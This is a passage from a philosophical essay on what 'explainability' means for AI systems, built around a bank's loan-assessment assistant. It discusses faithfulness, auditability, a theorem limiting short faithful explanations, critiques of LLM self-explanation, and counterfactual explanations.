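Citation faithfulness is an exception to the second premise because, by definition, a faithful citation must support its claim. If 75 of the assistant's 100 citations support their claims, at most 75 can be faithful. A citation that fails a test of support is therefore unfaithful, but one that passes may still be unfaithful for other reasons.

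Auditability can also depend on faithfulness, but only for some audits. An auditor checking whether the bank approved each version before using it needs signatures and dates, whether or not the assistant's explanations are true. An auditor checking whether postcodes caused refusals needs faithful evidence of the causes. If postcodes did cause refusals, but the bank kept only the assistant's written reasoning and that reasoning never mentioned them, the auditor would have a complete set of explanations that omitted a real cause.

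Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, recognize this difference in their own terms. They think that when a service robot has surprised its owner, a plausible explanation may be better than a true one if the owner is more likely to accept it. For forensic and compliance work, they require an "introspective" explanation, which comes from the same process that produced the decision. They warn that infinitely many explanations can fit the same decisions without being the actual reason for them.

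That requirement seems too strict for some audits, since a regulator can find out whether postcodes matter by rerunning applications with different postcodes, without seeing inside the model. A system can therefore be auditable without giving truthful explanations, as long as outsiders can get the evidence another way.

Intelligibility depends on faithfulness when the reader wants to understand the model itself. An applicant who believes a false account of the refusal may feel informed but doesn't understand why the bank refused. The program that comments on files avoids this problem only because its job is to help officers make better decisions. So the bank has to decide what an explanation should help its reader do before it can tell whether an unfaithful explanation could succeed.

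Interpretability makes unfaithful explanations easier to detect, but it doesn't prevent them. A bank that uses a scorecard could still send letters with random reasons for its decisions. An officer could then compare any letter with the points and find the error in a minute, while the same check on a language model could require a research project.

### A theorem about complete explanations

The table has systems that meet one sense and fail another. A bank would prefer a system that did everything well, but Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a model working in a complex environment cannot perform well and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

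Their result is an inequality. In words, the expected log perplexity of the model plus the expected length of the explanation is at least the expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the right output, up to small terms. In symbols,

E[−log₂ *Q*(*Y* | *X*)] + E[*N*(*X*) + 2 log₂(*N*(*X*) + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y* | *X*)] + *c*

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is the correct output for it, and E is the average over the cases the model encounters in its environment.

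*Q*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that the model gives to the right output. Perplexity is 1 divided by this probability, so a model that gives the right output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a log perplexity of 3 bits. A model that is certain and right has a log perplexity of zero, and higher values mean worse performance.

*N*(*X*) is the length of the explanation in bits, at 7 bits a character for plain English text. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability that the model gives to every possible output, to any desired precision.

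*C*(*Y* | *X*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *Y* when given *X*. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A typical string of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits because no program that prints it can be much shorter than the string itself. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the model, input or output.

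The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation can serve as part of a program that produces *Y* from *X*. Someone who has the explanation can recompute the model's probabilities, and then needs only about −log₂ *Q*(*Y* | *X*) more bits to identify the right output, since likely outputs can be given short codes, as in file compression. The explanation and these extra bits together therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces *Y* from *X*. The logarithmic term on the left accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

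### A toy case with 1,000 loans

Suppose the input is a batch of 1,000 applications and the right output is a list of 1,000 decisions, one bit for each. If the right decision is always to refuse applicants with a debt ratio above 43%, a very short program can compute the whole list, so the complexity is low. A model can then apply the rule perfectly and have a short, completely faithful explanation. In an environment this simple, the theorem allows the kind of model that Rudin recommends.

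Now suppose the right decisions follow no pattern, so no program much shorter than the list can compute them from the forms. Their complexity is then about 1,000 bits.

| Model | Log perplexity | Shortest completely faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and right about all 1,000 | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits: the list of decisions |
| Certain and right about the first 600, tosses a coin for the other 400 | 400 bits | About 600 bits: 600 decisions and "toss a coin for the rest" |
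| Tosses a coin every time | 1,000 bits | Very short: "toss a coin every time" |

For each model, the two quantities add up to about 1,000 bits. The first model performs perfectly but needs a long explanation, and the last has a short explanation but is useless. The logarithmic term could shorten the first model's explanation by at most about 20 bits, so, ignoring the constant, the explanation would still need about 980 bits, or 140 characters.

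### What the theorem leaves open

The proof uses length as a proxy for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang justify this by treating shortness as a necessary condition, since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. Showing that a necessary condition can't be met is enough for an impossibility result. But shortness isn't sufficient for interpretability. In the toy case, an officer would learn nothing from a 140-character explanation that packs 1,000 decisions into what looks like random text.

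The theorem also gives no threshold for when an explanation is too long, so Suzuki and Wang use human reading speed to set one. At 238 words a minute, someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with one billion parameters in a standard format takes up 16 billion bits, or four years of reading. Under their definition, the published parameters and code of such a model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but no one could read them through and understand them.

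The inequality also applies to explanations of a single input, provided they are completely faithful, meaning that they give the model's whole probability distribution for that input. This is demanding for a page of text, because the explanation would have to determine the probability of every possible page. For one loan, "refuse with probability 0.95, approve with probability 0.05" is already complete. The right decision takes up only one bit, so the theorem barely constrains how long this explanation must be. The explanation is also no use to the applicant, because it reproduces the model's behaviour without giving a reason.

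An ordinary explanation of one decision makes a smaller claim, such as "a different postcode would have led to approval". The validator can test that claim, and the theorem does not prevent it from being short, clear and true. This is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's recommendation to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application.

They add that their reasoning extends to a model's internal states if one counts those as part of the output. The output and any complete account of it would then be enormous. An engineer couldn't expect a short, exact description of everything the assistant computes, but answering the validator's question about postcodes doesn't require one.

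The theorem is less restrictive when the complexity of the environment is mostly noise. Suppose a separate coin toss decides each of the 1,000 loans. The complexity of the right list is still about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model also tosses a coin, and one sentence explains it completely. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that expected log perplexity can come close to expected complexity, but show that it doesn't in general. They also accept that nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment, so the claim that a particular use of AI is complex in the relevant sense remains a hypothesis.

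Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incompletely faithful. That is reasonable for explanations of a large model's entire behaviour, but it doesn't mean that regulators must tolerate false reasons. An explanation can be incompletely faithful because it leaves something out or because it states something untrue, and the theorem doesn't make untrue statements unavoidable. A bank could not use it to excuse a refusal notice that gave the debt ratio as the reason when the postcode was decisive.

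### Only accounts of the mechanism explain

Even if a system can meet one sense and fail another, the senses may still share a core that makes each a kind of explainability. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, looks for that core in the mechanism that produces a model's output. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) reserves "explanation", in its usual technical sense, for accounts of how a model actually produced an output, which he calls "mechanismal". He calls the texts that language models write when people ask them to explain themselves "exoplanations".

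Sarkar's argument starts with a loan officer asking the assistant why it refused. The assistant runs again and predicts another series of tokens. The new text cannot be a report of the first run unless the second run has access to information about the first, such as its activations. Sarkar calls this text a simulacrum of justification. He thinks requesting the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference, because the explanation is still ordinary output.

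In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the related view that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They argue that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is therefore well defined. They require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal, mechanistic and falsifiable.

Sarkar's own examples provide the best objection. He counts LIME and SHAP as mechanismal, but both can work from inputs and outputs alone. If an accurate account of a model's behaviour is enough for them to count, it should also be enough for a self-explanation. The assistant's statement that it would have approved the application with a different postcode is, if tests confirm it, at least as informative about the model as a LIME score. *Would this change your answer?* explicitly takes this approach, defining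 an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test rather than an account of internal computation.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models' self-explanations also helped users predict what the models would write when summarising news, but helped less with medical suggestions.

Sarkar could reply that LIME's scores depend on the model's behaviour from the start, even if they summarise it badly. A self-explanation has no such connection until somebody tests it, and self-explanations often fail these tests. In a summary of experiments, harrymayne1 (2025) reports that models cannot reliably describe cases in which they would have acted differently.

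The reply is a good reason to distrust untested self-explanations, but even on this view, a tested one can be informative. The reply also applies poorly to a chain of thought, which can influence the recommendation and so be part of the mechanism, even if it describes the mechanism incompletely.

Sarkar does not consistently require explanations to describe the model's mechanism either. He calls links to web sources "true explanations" because they rely on authorities separate from the model. A link to the lending policy can help an officer check a claim, but it doesn't show how the model produced the claim. He also accepts that users mainly need help with decisions. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does, and would gain little from an account of the language model. His argument strongly supports separating faithfulness from the other senses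 of explainability, but it doesn't identify a core that all the senses share.

### Explanation as an answer to someone's question

On a second view, the core is the question that an explanation answers. *Interpretable to Whom?*, a 2018 workshop paper, argued that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and described the different roles people can have in relation to it. *Explanation for Whom?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, goes further. A developer and a regulator may read the same feature-attribution plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because they want different questions answered.

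The paper compares this with a problem in the philosophy of science. On the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. At the bank, the refusal follows from the rule that nobody with a ratio above 43% gets a loan and the fact that this applicant's ratio is 46%. That deduction may satisfy an applicant who asks why the bank refused instead of approving, but the same valid deduction doesn't help one who asks why the bank counted a car loan that ended in March.

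The paper therefore proposes a property of records called hospitality, rather than a single better explanation or a separate one for each audience. A hospitable record contains labelled answers to several legitimate questions about the same decision and leaves any disagreement between the answers visible. The bank's record might state for the applicant that the ratio exceeded the cap, and for the validator that a different postcode would have reversed the recommendation. An applicant who saw both entries would know that the ratio alone did not determine the recommendation.

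An answer can satisfy the person who asked and still be false. If explaining means satisfying a questioner, a bank could succeed by telling applicants whatever they are willing to believe. Defenders can reply that an explanation must be true as well as relevant to the question. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) kept these requirements separate. It proposed judging interpretations by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy, and made only relevancy relative to a human audience. Hospitality also requires that all the answers come from the same decision, so the bank could not invent a different answer for each reader.

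That deals with false answers better than with missing questions. An applicant who doesn't know that postcodes matter will not ask about them, and somebody has to decide which questions are legitimate enough to include. A shared record helps only if the bank includes the validator's question and lets the applicant read the answer. The view explains why intelligibility varies between readers, but faithfulness is still needed to keep the answers true, and auditability to prevent the bank from choosing all the questions.

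### Dropping or narrowing the word

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for giving up much of the search for explanations. Their position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, is about explanations produced after the fact to help users trust complex models. It doesn't reject interpretable models or deny that explanation tools can help developers find faults.

They describe a paradox in such explanations. A deep explanation follows the model's computation faithfully but is too complicated for most users. A superficial one is easy to understand but leaves out or misrepresents what the model did. They therefore propose four replacements:

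- Interactive AI, in which experts verify and certify how well a system performs.
- AI epistemology, which would give the field firmer scientific foundations.
- User-sensible AI, which adapts systems to particular groups of users.
- Model-centred interpretability, which is faithful technical analysis of models.

Their comparison is with acetaminophen. Doctors have used this painkiller safely for decades because of clinical tests, although nobody fully understands how it works.

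Part of the paradox comes from the definitions. Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or of scores for the importance of variables. They add that if the second model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. Under this definition, explainable AI cannot succeed completely, whatever researchers discover. The definition also leaves no obvious place for a short statement about one decision, such as "A different postcode would have led to approval." This statement is superficial because it describes almost none of the computation, but it can be true and an applicant can understand it.

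Verification cannot fully replace explanation either. Afroogh and colleagues say that a perfectly accurate system would need no explanations in practice. But if a model used postcodes, among other things, to predict perfectly who would repay a loan, a regulator could still ask whether the bank may refuse people on that basis. Real lenders also have trouble verifying refusals, because someone who never receives a loan has no chance to repay it.

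They could answer that experts can verify more than accuracy. A certification test could include changing postcodes, and a bank would not be allowed to use a model that failed. They could also say that a misleading explanation is worse than none, and they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations. This result is a reason not to rely on explanations to reveal bias, but it doesn't separate the harm done by the explanations from the harm done by the biased predictions.

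The answer works for faults that affect many people, but certification, like an audit, could miss an error about one person, such as the finished car loan. Afroogh and colleagues list meaningful recourse among the aims of the explanations they criticise, so any replacement would have to provide it. They are right that "explanation" covers too much, but banning the word would still leave the applicant's question unanswered.

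### One definition for every explanation

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change. They argue that a good explanation must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact it might include.

The loan case shows why the better explanation could depend on what the applicant believes, even when the facts about the model are the same. "With debts of $1,720 a month, you would have been approved" may be true, but it will baffle an applicant who thinks her debts are only $1,600. It would be more useful to tell her that the bank counted a $240 car loan. An applicant who already knows the amount but has never heard of the cap needs to be told about the cap.

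This definition could connect faithfulness with intelligibility. Someone can check the counterfactual claim against the model, and the part about beliefs fits that claim to a listener. Mahon and colleagues also argue that their definition helps explain why language model outputs are hard to explain well. One likely difficulty is that a small change almost anywhere in a long input may alter the output, which leaves too many possible facts to choose from.

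The definition is too narrow to cover explainability in general. Whether paragraph 12 supports a 43% ceiling doesn't depend on what the loan officer believes, and whether the bank deleted log entries isn't about explaining an output. The definition could also be hard to apply, because a bank that sends thousands of notices doesn't know what each applicant believes.

According to its title, Mahon and colleagues' paper defines good explanations, so omitting grounding and auditability would not be a flaw in the definition. The bank could also learn what an applicant believes by asking, as a good loan officer does, or by listing the debts it counted so that the applicant can spot the surprising one. But even if everyone adopted the definition, the bank would still need two kinds of evidence. It would have to rerun the model to see whether lower debts lead to approval, and test the notice on applicants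 to see whether they learned something they didn't already believe.
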